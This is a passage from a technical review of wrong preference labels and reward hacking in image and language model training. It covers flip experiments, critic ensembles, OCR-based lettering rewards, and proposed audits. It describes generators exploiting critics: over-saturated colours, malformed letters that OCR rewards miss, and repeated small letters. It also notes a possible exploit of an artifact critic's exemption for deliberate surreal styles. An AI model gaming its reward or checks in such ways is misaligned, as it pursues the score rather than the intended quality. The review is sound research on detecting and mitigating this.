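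*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model's own preference to estimate whether each label is correct, reversed or close to a tie. Given one pair with a flipped label and one without, at the same flip rate, the method ranks the flipped pair as more suspect about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Adaptive-DPO nevertheless did much better than ordinary DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its ImageReward score was 0.43 with the original labels and 0.39, 0.34 and 0.31 with 10%, 20% and 30% of them flipped. At 30%, it lost about 21% of the gain, compared with 68% for ordinary DPO.

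Resistance to the added flips explains only part of Adaptive-DPO's lead over ordinary DPO. The lead was already 0.27 points with the original labels and grew to 0.36 with 30% flips. Zhang and colleagues attribute the initial lead to minority labels already in Pick-a-Pic, but ordinary DPO was also a weak baseline on this model, scoring 0.16 compared with 0.31 for fine-tuning on the winning images alone. On SDXL, where DPO easily beat this kind of fine-tuning, Adaptive-DPO's lead with the original labels was only 0.08.

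The exact weighting formula also affects the score. A version that replaces $d\,v$ with its square root scored 0.21 on the original labels, and one that uses a sigmoid scored 0.07, below ordinary DPO.

### Early tests with a separate critic

Two language-model studies from 2023 trained separate reward models on deliberately noisy labels. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator that uses language models in place of human annotators. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people 65% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (66%). But the simulator using only that prompt gave qualitatively different results from human feedback, especially for over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking.

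A simulator that matched the average human agreement rate did not reproduce the effect of human labels on training. Dubois and colleagues therefore created 13 simulated annotators with different models and prompts, and flipped 25% of the preferences at random. This simulator did reproduce over-optimisation.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the whole sequence from wrong labels to a trained critic to an optimised model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement as the "gold" judge and labelled pairs of replies from a smaller language model. In one version of the data, 25% of the labels were wrong. Coste and colleagues trained much smaller reward models on each version and used them for best-of-$n$ selection with up to 12,500 samples and for 3,000 steps of PPO, a policy-gradient method that scores the model's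 new outputs. The gold judge then scored the results.

Coste and colleagues chose to corrupt 25% of the labels because human annotators often disagree at about that rate or more. But two annotators who are each independently wrong 25% of the time disagree on 37.5% of pairs, so the experiment corresponds to fairly unreliable annotators, though their disagreement rate is still within the range that Coste and colleagues cite.

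Coste and colleagues mainly aimed to test ensembles. They trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-$n$ selection, averaging prevented over-optimisation when the labels were clean but not when 25% of the labels were flipped. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented it in both cases.

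If one model overrates a reply much more than the others do, it raises the mean but does not set the lowest score. Neither method can detect an error that all five models learned equally from their shared labels.

Label noise also increased the benefit of ensembles. With clean labels, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score of best-of-$n$ selection by about 30% over a single model, and with noisy labels the improvement was about 75%. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold judge's scale, so the fact that the benefit grew is more informative than its size.

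In PPO with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to stop over-optimisation, which substantially reduced final performance. The two cautious ensembles needed a penalty of only 0.01, with no notable loss of performance.

Later work has tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one reward model three output heads instead of training three complete models, and reports similar gold performance. Research on noisy labels also continues in papers such as *CleanRM* (2026), which is about training reward models on noisy feedback with the help of a few clean labels.

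### Random flips and flips tied to length

The 2023 experiments used only random flips. Most of the newer comparisons use flips tied to a property of the reply, but they train language models directly on preferences, so they no longer include a separate critic. The comparison of random and length-based flips in *Learning Where It Matters* used Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. The table gives the share of test pairs on which the trained model favours the better reply:

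| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | DPO, length-based flips | Dr.DPO, random flips | Dr.DPO, length-based flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

For ordinary DPO, flipping 10% of labels based on length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. Dr.DPO's accuracy eventually fell below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned a rule that is wrong more often than right. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since DPO did slightly better with 20% length-based flips than with 10%.

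Random flips are still harmful. The same paper trained Mistral-7B with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. Before preference training, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of pairwise comparisons, was 17.1%. Training raised it to 32.1% with the original labels, but only to 25.1% when 20% of the labels were flipped at random. The flips removed 47% of the gain, almost the same share as in the image pilot.

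Cho and colleagues also found large drops in performance from random flips, using the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They measured each model's win rate against a model trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. As the flip rate rose from 5% to 30%, Dr.DPO's win rate fell from 51% to 34%, while their own method's fell from 67% to 62%. The test has only 80 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

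Xu, Ye and colleagues used flips tied to several properties of a pair, including the length of the replies and how predictable the model finds them. They trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on two datasets, and measured its accuracy on clean test pairs and how often another language model preferred its replies to those of the model before DPO:

| Labels flipped | Accuracy, HH_Golden | Win rate, HH_Golden | Accuracy, UltraFeedback | Win rate, UltraFeedback |
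|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 61.8% | 60.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 51.9% | 64.4% |

Test accuracy was a poor guide to output quality. Flipping 10% of the labels in HH_Golden reduced accuracy by only about 5 points, but the win rate dropped from 87% to 34%. The model's own replies became worse than before training, even though it could still identify the better reply in nearly every test pair. With 40% of the labels flipped in UltraFeedback, the model could barely identify the better reply, but its own replies were still better than before training.

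Xu, Ye and colleagues suggest that HH_Golden is especially vulnerable because its winning and losing replies come from clearly different distributions, which encourages overfitting. They didn't test random flips for comparison, so their results don't show how much of the damage came from the pattern of the flips.

Patterned errors can also be easier to correct than random ones if the developer knows which property to look for. Xu, Ye and colleagues' method estimates each pair's chance of being flipped, which in these tests it did from the length of the replies alone. With 40% of pairs flipped on UltraFeedback, its accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 51.9% for DPO. The test suited the method because length was one of the properties that determined the flips.

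### The missing image experiment

A limited search found no published study that corrupts an image critic's training labels and then uses the critic as an online reward for a generator. Zhang and colleagues studied images but did not use a critic. Coste and colleagues used a critic with randomly flipped labels, but they worked on text. The newer studies also worked on text, using patterned flips and no separate critic.

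Combining these designs would fill the gap. A large image critic could serve as the gold judge and label the pairs used to train smaller critics, so researchers would know which labels were wrong. One small critic would learn from the unaltered labels and a second from labels with 20% flipped at random. For a third, the researchers would flip the same number of labels, but only on pairs in which the glossier image had lost. They would then train the same generator against each critic with GRPO, using the same prompts, number of steps and KL penalty, with three random seeds per critic for nine runs in total.

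Earlier work that Coste and colleagues build on showed that over-optimisation also happens without label noise, so the critic with unaltered labels is a necessary control. Running DPO on the same three sets of pairs would separate the direct effect of wrong labels from the additional effect of optimising against a critic.

The critic trained on glossy flips will probably be less accurate than the one trained on random flips, so a difference between their generators could reflect a worse critic. To control for this, the researchers could train further critics at several flip rates and choose one from each kind of noise, matched for accuracy on clean held-out pairs. If the generators trained against these two critics improved and declined in the same way, that would count against the claim that the pattern of errors matters beyond its effect on accuracy.

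Throughout training, the researchers would track the small critic's score, the gold judge's score and the share of glossy images. People who don't know which critic each generator was trained against would also compare samples, because the generator might exploit a weakness that the small critic shares with the gold judge. With 1,000 independent comparisons between two generators, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points.

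If the text results carry over to images, random flips should mainly slow or reduce the improvement. With the glossy flips, the small critic's score should keep rising, while the gold score and human ratings should improve at first and then fall as the generator comes to produce mostly glossy images.

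## What do generators trained on real image critics learn to exploit?

Researchers who train image generators on existing critics have reported several recurring failures, such as garish colours and malformed letters. They did not control the labels used to train those critics, so the cause of each failure can only be inferred.

Hong and colleagues made the broadest comparison in January 2026. They trained the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro on four rewards: HPS v2; Grounding DINO, an object detector used to check for the objects named in the prompt; ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and the detector. During each run of about 3,000 steps, they tracked eight scores, most of which were not used in training.

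Training with the HPS reward raised the HPS score and the Aesthetic Score (a small network's estimate of how attractive an image is) but lowered the detector and prompt-match scores. The published curves for this run stop at 1,200 steps because its metrics collapsed soon afterwards. Training with the detector and ORM rewards raised their own scores but lowered HPS, the Aesthetic Score and DeQA (a measure of technical image quality). PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward (a vision-language model that scores images) showed no consistent upward trend under any reward. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains.

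The images differed in the same way. HPS training produced vibrant backgrounds and over-saturated colours, even with the detector added. The detector and ORM rewards led to simpler, less varied scenes centred on the objects in the prompt. Artifacts appeared under every reward, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues' measurements better support the claim that training mostly failed to remove artifacts than their stronger claim that these artifacts are a universal pattern of reward hacking. In these runs, the score from ArtifactReward, their own artifact critic, which was not used for training, did not rise meaningfully under any reward. On EvalAlign, a benchmark where a vision-language model rates an image's faithfulness to reality, the untrained 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.764 and the four trained versions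 scored between 0.756 and 0.784. The larger model started at 0.869 and ended between 0.854 and 0.896. If training had taught the generator to make many more artifacts, these scores should have fallen further.

### Clean images against faulty ones

Hong and colleagues also tested the critics directly. They collected 202 pairs, each a clean and a faulty image for the same prompt, and checked which image got the higher score. A tie counts as half in the accuracy column. MANIQA is another measure of technical image quality.

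| Critic | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

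With 202 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so HPS and DeQA did no better than chance. The Aesthetic Score and MANIQA gave the faulty image the higher score more often than chance would explain.

The detector and HPS would affect training differently, despite their similar results of 0.58 and 0.53. The detector gave both images the same score in 71% of pairs and scored the clean image higher in 78% of the rest. A detector reward therefore does little to discourage or encourage artifacts. HPS never tied, so in 47% of pairs it would have rewarded the generator for the faulty image. In one pair, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS scored the clean image 0.227 and the faulty one 0.290.

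### Adding ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of the other rewards. On the WISE benchmark, where GPT-4o rates the images, the results for HPS were:

| Training | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

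ArtifactReward improved realism but somewhat reduced aesthetic quality, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. HPS alone had raised the smaller model's realism but lowered the larger model's. A biased critic can apparently improve a weak generator even if it makes a stronger generator worse.

GPT-4o is a questionable judge of artifacts, since it missed most of the faulty images when Burgess and colleagues asked it directly. The WISE ratings may therefore reflect colour and lighting more than malformed anatomy. However, the EvalAlign result is consistent with them. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the smaller model's EvalAlign faithfulness score from 0.757 to 0.930.

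ArtifactReward also makes errors, and it scored the faulty image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs. Hong and colleagues refined its question using about 200 labelled images, but they don't state whether those images overlap with the pairs. If they do, 0.80 is too high. The refined question also includes an instruction to disregard "any deliberate artistic styles or intentional surreal elements". A generator could exploit that exemption by making its distortions look deliberate. Hong and colleagues used ArtifactReward only alongside other rewards, so their results don't show what a generator would do if trained on ArtifactReward alone.

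### The same critic, different generators

Over-saturation under HPS also appears in *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one of the first applications of GRPO to image generation. Training on HPS-v2.1 alone tended to give images an unnatural, "oily" look. The paper's measurements for two generators show how much the outcome depends on the starting point. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, and the GenEval benchmark uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions.

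| Generator | Reward | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.421 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPS | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.521 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPS and CLIP | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.522 |
| FLUX | None | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| FLUX | HPS | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| FLUX | HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

HPS training improved every measure for the older generator. For FLUX, which was much better to begin with, the HPS score rose while both measures of prompt match fell. Adding the CLIP score as a second reward reversed this decline and made the images look more natural.

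*Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) reports a similar contrast for inpainting, where a model fills in a missing part of a picture. HPS v2 gives higher scores to bright light, rich detail and vivid colour. Training with it made BrushNet's already vibrant images excessively bright and intricate, but made FLUX.1 Fill's plain images more pleasing.

Other critics push generators towards other looks. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a generator trained on HPS v2 kept scoring higher while its images became severely over-saturated at around step 160. Training on UnifiedReward instead made the images drift more slowly, towards an unnatural dark style. The two runs drifted in opposite directions, so the look can't simply be a side effect of GRPO.

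Ma and colleagues ran the DanceGRPO algorithm with ImageReward, PickScore, HPS v2 and their own HPSv3. All four critics improved the images. The researchers, who were judging their own critic, report that HPSv3 gave more natural saturation, smoother lighting, fewer artifacts and less reward hacking. HPSv3 also differs from HPS v2 in its model, images and annotation, so the comparison can't show which difference helped.

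Training can also reduce variety without making any single image worse. Xue and colleagues show that different random seeds produced similar images after training. They leave out the KL penalty by default because it made little difference to performance. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty kept images diverse when they trained on PickScore. Without it, quality scores held up but the images converged on a single style. The two findings are compatible if Xue and colleagues' performance measures didn't capture variety.

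### Rewards for counts and lettering

Poor images can score well with a critic that has a narrow target. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's detector-based reward, and accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.95 both with and without a KL penalty. On a separate set of prompts, the DeQA quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. A reward for legible text had a similar but smaller effect. Text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.93 without the penalty and 0.92 with it, while DeQA ended at 3.66 without the penalty and 4.06 with it.

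Liu and colleagues claim "very little reward hacking", but this applies only to the runs with a well-tuned penalty. They acknowledge that the penalty lengthens training and that some prompts still show reward hacking. They also say that the penalised model eventually reaches the same task score as the unpenalised one while keeping its image quality, so the penalty isn't equivalent to stopping early.

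For lettering, the reward is usually based on optical character recognition (OCR), in which a model reads the text in an image. Liu and colleagues use

$$r=\max\left(1-\frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\,0\right)$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of characters requested and $N_e$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the text that the OCR model reads into the requested text. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TextPecker*, found that both OCR models and general vision-language models usually miss malformed letters. They fill in damaged characters from context, and they skip text that is too blurred or distorted to read with confidence.

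Both behaviors inflate the reward. Suppose the prompt asks for a sign that says "COFFEE" and the generator leaves a stroke out of one E. If the OCR model still reads "COFFEE", $N_e$ is zero and the reward is 1. If it marked the damaged letter as unreadable, the reward would be 0.83. A smear of fake lettering under the word also doesn't lower the reward if the OCR model skips it.

Zhu and colleagues built a replacement that marks malformed characters. Annotators corrected OCR readings of generated images and flagged each character with blur, warping, or missing or extra strokes that made it harder to recognise. This gave about 690,000 labelled samples, a sample being a whole image or a single text region. A model trained on these alone did poorly on unfamiliar defects, so Zhu and colleagues added synthetic Chinese characters with strokes deleted, swapped or inserted. The structural part of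 the reward is

$$S_Q=\text{clip}\left(1-\omega\frac{N_a}{N_P},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where $N_a$ of the $N_P$ characters are malformed and clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. With their setting of $\omega=5$, the damaged E lowers this score to 0.17. If a fifth of the characters are malformed, it reaches zero.

Training FLUX on the combined reward raised its text accuracy by 38.3% and its structural quality by 31.6% over the original model, and outperformed training on an OCR reward. TextPecker supplied both the reward and the evaluation scores, so some of these gains could come from the generator exploiting TextPecker's errors.

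*Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages* (2024) describes a cruder exploit. The generator's reward was based on the probabilities an OCR model assigned to characters, and the generator learned to draw many small copies of the same letter. A penalty based on the number of characters addressed this.

### Is training through the critic's gradient still riskier?

In a January 2024 paper on large-scale reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of training Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward. The two methods that backpropagate through the critic, ReFL and DRaFT, often produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise. Human raters ranked the paper's policy gradient method first of five, DRaFT third and ReFL fourth.

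ReFL also raised the score much further than the policy gradient method did, to 1.29 compared with 0.85, so its worse images might be due to stronger optimisation rather than to using the critic's gradient. DRaFT is a fairer comparison because it reached 0.82. But the policy gradient method also included the generator's original training loss to limit over-optimisation, so the critic's gradient may not have been the only relevant difference.

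Newer policy gradient methods optimise a critic's score as strongly as backpropagation does. In Xue and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older policy gradient method, DDPO, raised HPS-v2.1 from 0.239 to 0.297. ReFL, which backpropagates through the critic, reached 0.357, and DanceGRPO, a newer policy gradient method, reached 0.365. The collapse at step 160 in *Pref-GRPO* and the over-saturation in Janus-Pro also happened without access to the critic's gradient. Early policy gradients may have seemed safer partly because they optimised more weakly. Kim and Sim's experiments still suggest that the gradient gives a generator an extra way to exploit a critic, but avoiding it no longer offers much protection.

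### How much of this comes from wrong labels?

As far as published work shows, nobody has traced any of these failures to wrong labels. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), attributes reward hacking mainly to other causes: the loss of information when complex human aims become a single score, training that pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the critic's data, and the way models and critics adapt to each other. Label noise could still contribute to any particular failure, so each needs its own explanation.

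Wrong labels are an unlikely cause of malformed lettering. The correct training label for a damaged E is "E", because an OCR model is supposed to read damaged text. A second annotator would give the same label, so the critic would still accept the malformed letter. Unusual generated letterforms may add to the problem, but the main cause is that the critic was trained to identify text and not to judge how well it is drawn. Detector rewards for object counts have the same problem when they ignore image quality.

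Generators trained against image critics can lose variety. Labels for single images or pairs can't record whether a generator's outputs all look alike. Every image in a uniform set could deserve its high score, so correcting labels wouldn't restore variety.

**Artifacts under HPS.** This case is harder to explain. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that HPS predicts human preferences correctly 73% of the time on two preference datasets, far above its 53% on pairs of clean and faulty images. Annotators may have genuinely preferred some faulty images for their colour or composition. They may also have overlooked small faults, which would make the labels wrong. Or HPS's training data may have included too few artifacts like Janus-Pro's. A critic can also fail to learn from correct labels, for example if its encoder shrinks the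 image until a malformed finger is no longer visible.

As an inexpensive first test, researchers could ask people which image they prefer overall in each of Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs. If people chose the faulty image about as often as HPS did, and mostly in the same pairs, then HPS would be predicting overall preference as it was trained to, and the problem would be using overall preference as the target. If they nearly always chose the clean image, HPS would be failing to predict overall preference. Researchers could then enlarge the faulty regions and score the images again to see whether HPS had missed the faults because they were small, and relabel similar pairs in its training data.

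Random labelling mistakes are a poor explanation for over-saturation in generated images, because they don't favour vivid images. More plausibly, annotators share a bias towards vivid colour when they judge quickly. That bias would count as label noise if the same annotators would choose differently after a careful look.

But correct labels could produce the same bias. If people prefer the more colourful image in most training pairs, and hardly any image in the data is too colourful, a critic could learn that more colour is better and apply the rule far beyond the range where it holds. The improvement in the plain images of FLUX.1 Fill fits this explanation, because the critic's bias favoured changes that made those images look better. On present evidence, this explanation is more likely than biased labels, though nobody has tested one against the other.

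To test whether a critic rewards too much saturation, researchers could raise the saturation of ordinary images in small steps. At each step, they would record the critic's score and ask people to compare the result with the original. If the score keeps rising after people start to prefer the original, they would count how many training images are saturated beyond that point. Very few such images would suggest that the critic is extrapolating. If there are many and they usually won their comparisons, the next step would be to relabel them.

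**Poorer prompt match in FLUX.** Here the training algorithm contributed too. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, trained FLUX with DanceGRPO and with a modified version, using identical rewards. The modified version replaces the usual advantage with

$$A_i=\text{sign}(\Delta r)\,|\Delta r|^{1+\gamma}$$

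where $\Delta r$ is the difference between an image's score and its group's average, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. It also normalises over the whole batch instead of each group. With $\gamma=1$, a gap that is ten times smaller gets an advantage a hundred times smaller, so near-ties have little influence. GenEval was 0.67 with this version and 0.54 with ordinary DanceGRPO. The critics and their labels were the same in both runs, so wrong labels alone can't account for the drop. They could still be behind some of the small score differences that ordinary GRPO magnifies.

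Ba and colleagues also suggest that weak critics are easier to exploit. When they trained a generator on the CLIP score alone, that score rose by 7.3% in 400 steps, while HPS fell by 2.8% and their other preference critic by 4.4%. CLIP predicted human preferences correctly only 60% of the time. This low accuracy isn't evidence of wrong labels, because CLIP was trained to match images with captions, not to predict preferences.

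They also argue that training towards one global target causes reward hacking because the highest score a good image can reach varies by prompt. But the target in the loss they criticise is a constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient. Whatever the constant is, the danger comes from raising the score after a prompt's images can no longer improve.

Relabelling would be the most direct way to find out whether wrong labels contributed to a failure. Researchers would collect images from the trained generator that the critic scores highly but people dislike. They would then use the critic's own features to find the most similar images in its training data, and select the pairs in which those images won. New annotators would judge these pairs under the original instructions, mixed with ordinary pairs of similar difficulty, without knowing which were which. If they overturn 20% of the ordinary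 labels and 35% of the suspect ones, about 140 pairs of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference.

A higher rate of overturned labels would show that errors were present near the failure, but not that they caused it. To test that, the researchers would correct those labels, retrain the critic and score the bad images again. As a control, they would retrain a second critic with the same number of corrections made elsewhere in the data. If only the first critic stops overrating the bad images, and a generator trained against it no longer develops the fault, wrong labels were a cause.

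## How can wrong labels be found, avoided or made less harmful?

To reduce label noise or its effects, developers can collect labels differently, check the finished labels, or change how the critic learns from them. Most tests of these remedies use randomly flipped labels, but a generator mainly exploits errors tied to something it can learn to produce.

### Asking about one item at a time

Near-ties make preference labels unstable, and one way to avoid them is to have annotators judge a single item. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had five annotators label AI-generated videos in two ways. The annotators passed or failed a single video on a specific criterion, such as whether a person's body is deformed, and in a separate task compared two videos.

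| Task | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail one video | 77.3% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Compare two videos | 54.7% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It gives a fairer comparison here than raw agreement because the comparison task must have offered more than two answers, which gave annotators more ways to disagree. With only two, 54.7% agreement would mean an alpha of about 0.1. The gap between alpha and kappa, which shrinks as the number of ratings grows, implies a small sample of about 70 single videos and 60 comparisons.

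Results from other video datasets also suggest that annotators agree more on yes/no questions than on graded scales. Lian and colleagues cite VideoScore, which used a graded scale and had a kappa below 0.1 in one trial, and VisionReward, whose yes/no checklists reached about 89% agreement. But higher agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, and a pass/fail label can't separate a good video from an excellent one.

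### Turning passes and fails into scores

Lian and colleagues collected pass/fail labels for 250,000 videos and used them to build preference pairs. They treated every passing video as better than every failing one, even if the two came from different prompts, so a prompt with only one video could still contribute to training. Pairs within a prompt and pairs across prompts gave almost the same accuracy on held-out videos (76.8% and 76.7% for deformity and physical plausibility).

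Pairing videos from different prompts also puts all scores on a common scale, which pairs from the same prompt can't do. But the critic can then lower its loss by learning which prompts are difficult. If most videos of gymnasts fail and most videos of landscapes pass, a critic that scores every landscape above every gymnast would rank many pairs correctly without detecting any faults.

One wrong label also does more damage because each video appears, on average, in about four of the 500,000 training pairs, and a careless labeling pass repeats the same error in each.

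The other change is to the loss. Lian and colleagues add 150,000 pairs of passing videos and treat each pair as a tie:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}=-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. It rises to 1.13 for a gap of 2 and to 2.02 for a gap of 4.

Lian and colleagues expect ties between passing videos to remove spikes in the critic's scores. The ordinary loss only pushes passing videos above failing ones and does not limit the gaps among the passing videos. A critic can therefore give a few of them very high scores because they share some superficial feature, and the generator then learns to produce that feature. The ties pull these scores back towards those of the other passing videos.

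Suppose a critic scores three passing videos and one failing video 8, 4, 4 and 0. GRPO's advantages are then about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so the generator learns as much from the video scored 8 as from the failing one. If the ties reduce the top score to 4.2, the advantages become about 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.7, and the generator learns mainly to avoid the failure. Lian and colleagues observed smaller advantages for the top-ranked videos during training.

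But this protection can disappear once the generator stops making failing videos. If all four videos pass, with scores of 4.2, 4, 4 and 4, GRPO rescales the 0.2 lead into an advantage of 1.7. The ties also can't correct a wrong pass. If annotators passed a faulty but glossy video, it no longer outscores the good videos, but it still scores as well as they do.

Lian and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo, a video generator, with DanceGRPO and different critics:

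| Critic used as the reward | Critic's accuracy | Human fidelity (VBench2) | Motion quality (VideoAlign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 0.843 | −0.10 |
| VideoAlign's motion-quality critic | | 0.870 | 0.16 |
| Pass/fail pairs | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| Pass/fail pairs, ties among passes and among fails | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.07 |
| Pass/fail pairs, ties among passes | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |

Adding ties among passing videos more than doubled the gain in human fidelity, although the critic's accuracy improved by less than one point. Ties among failing videos removed most of this benefit, probably because one failing video can be much worse than another. Lian and colleagues recommend ties only when a shared "pass" means any remaining difference in quality is negligible, which may be true for the number of fingers on a hand but not for beauty.

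Most of the improvement wouldn't carry over to still images, because it came from the part of the fidelity score that measures whether a person looks the same throughout a video. That part rose from 0.786 to 0.860, while the anatomy score barely changed, from 0.915 to 0.916. With a different critic architecture, the ties raised the anatomy score from 0.915 to 0.931, so the method may still help with malformed bodies.

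All these scores are automatic, and the comparison doesn't follow one critic's score as quality declines, so it is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. It also doesn't test the new labelling method, because all the pairs came from pass/fail labels.

Lian and colleagues also tested the cross-entropy term that RewardDance adds to the Bradley-Terry loss. Adding it left the critic's accuracy about the same, but lowered human fidelity after training from 0.900 to 0.883 and motion quality from 0.33 to 0.12. They attribute this to a smaller average score gap between passing and failing videos, which fell from 3.72 to 2.97. GRPO rescales the scores, so shrinking every gap by the same proportion wouldn't matter. The term must also have changed the relative gaps between videos.

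### Using real images as winners

Researchers can avoid preference labels by constructing each pair so that one image is better. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) propose this in *When Preference Labels Fall Short* because both images in an ordinary pair may be poor. They show preferred images from Pick-a-Pic with visible artifacts or unnatural colours.

Chen and colleagues start with professional photographs from HPDv3. A saliency model, which predicts where people look, finds the most important region of each photograph. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then redraws that region, usually making it worse, and they discard cases where the damage is negligible. They label the original photograph the winner and the damaged copy the loser.

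The generator first learns to make images closer to the photographs than to its own earlier output. It then trains on the pairs with Diffusion-DPO. Chen and colleagues report that training with only 512 pairs gave results comparable to preference-based methods for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium on automatic measures. *RealDPO* (2025) also uses real data as the winners in DPO.

An annotator's mistake can't reverse a pair made from a photograph and its damaged copy, but the choice of photographs can introduce a bias. Chen and colleagues keep only photographs with above-average colourfulness. The two images in each pair have nearly the same colours, so the pairs shouldn't push the generator towards vivid images. The first stage might, because it pulls the generator towards the whole set of colourful photographs.

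The losing images also show only the faults that Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes when it redraws part of an image. A critic trained on such pairs might learn to recognise redrawn regions and miss the faults of a newer generator. Chen and colleagues train the generator directly on the pairs, so their experiments don't test this.

### Ranking labels for review

If a dataset already exists, an audit can direct human reviewers to the most suspicious labels:

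1. Split the data into five parts, keeping all images for the same prompt in one part.
2. Train a critic on four parts and apply it to the fifth. Repeat this until every example has a prediction from a critic that never saw its label.
3. Find the probability that the critic gives to each recorded label. If the label is "pass" and the critic's probability of a pass is 0.04, the label is highly suspicious.
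4. Sort the examples by this probability and send those with the lowest values to new annotators, who see neither the old label nor the critic's prediction. Mix in randomly chosen examples to measure how often the new annotators overturn ordinary labels.

A critic used to check a label must not have been trained on that label, because it may have memorised it, and a wrong label would then look plausible. Averaging the predictions of several critics with different encoders reduces the influence of any one critic's quirks.

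Reviewing the most suspicious labels first can find many more errors than reviewing the same number at random. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, including half of the 1,000 most suspicious ones. Reviewing the 1,000 most suspicious labels would find 500 errors, while reviewing 1,000 random labels would find about 100.

A label flagged as suspicious may still be correct. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, on five language datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 6.1% of UltraFeedback, but 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, a set of human preferences. They call these figures estimated noise ratios. If 48% of SHP's labels were wrong, they would be little better than random guesses. More likely, many of the choices were close or depended on taste, so no model could predict them well.

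An audit fails in the opposite way when the critics have learned the annotators' bias. Of 1,000 images like the glossy ones in the toy example, 950 have artifacts, and annotators passed 90% of those. A critic trained on similar images, but not on these labels, would still give a pass a probability of about 0.90. The 855 wrong passes would therefore look normal, while the 97 or so fails would look suspicious, even though about 95 of them are correct.

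Reviewers need to check a random sample of each recognisable kind of image, including images where the critics and the labels agree. They also need time to zoom in, or they may repeat the original labelling mistake.

### Flipping suspicious labels automatically

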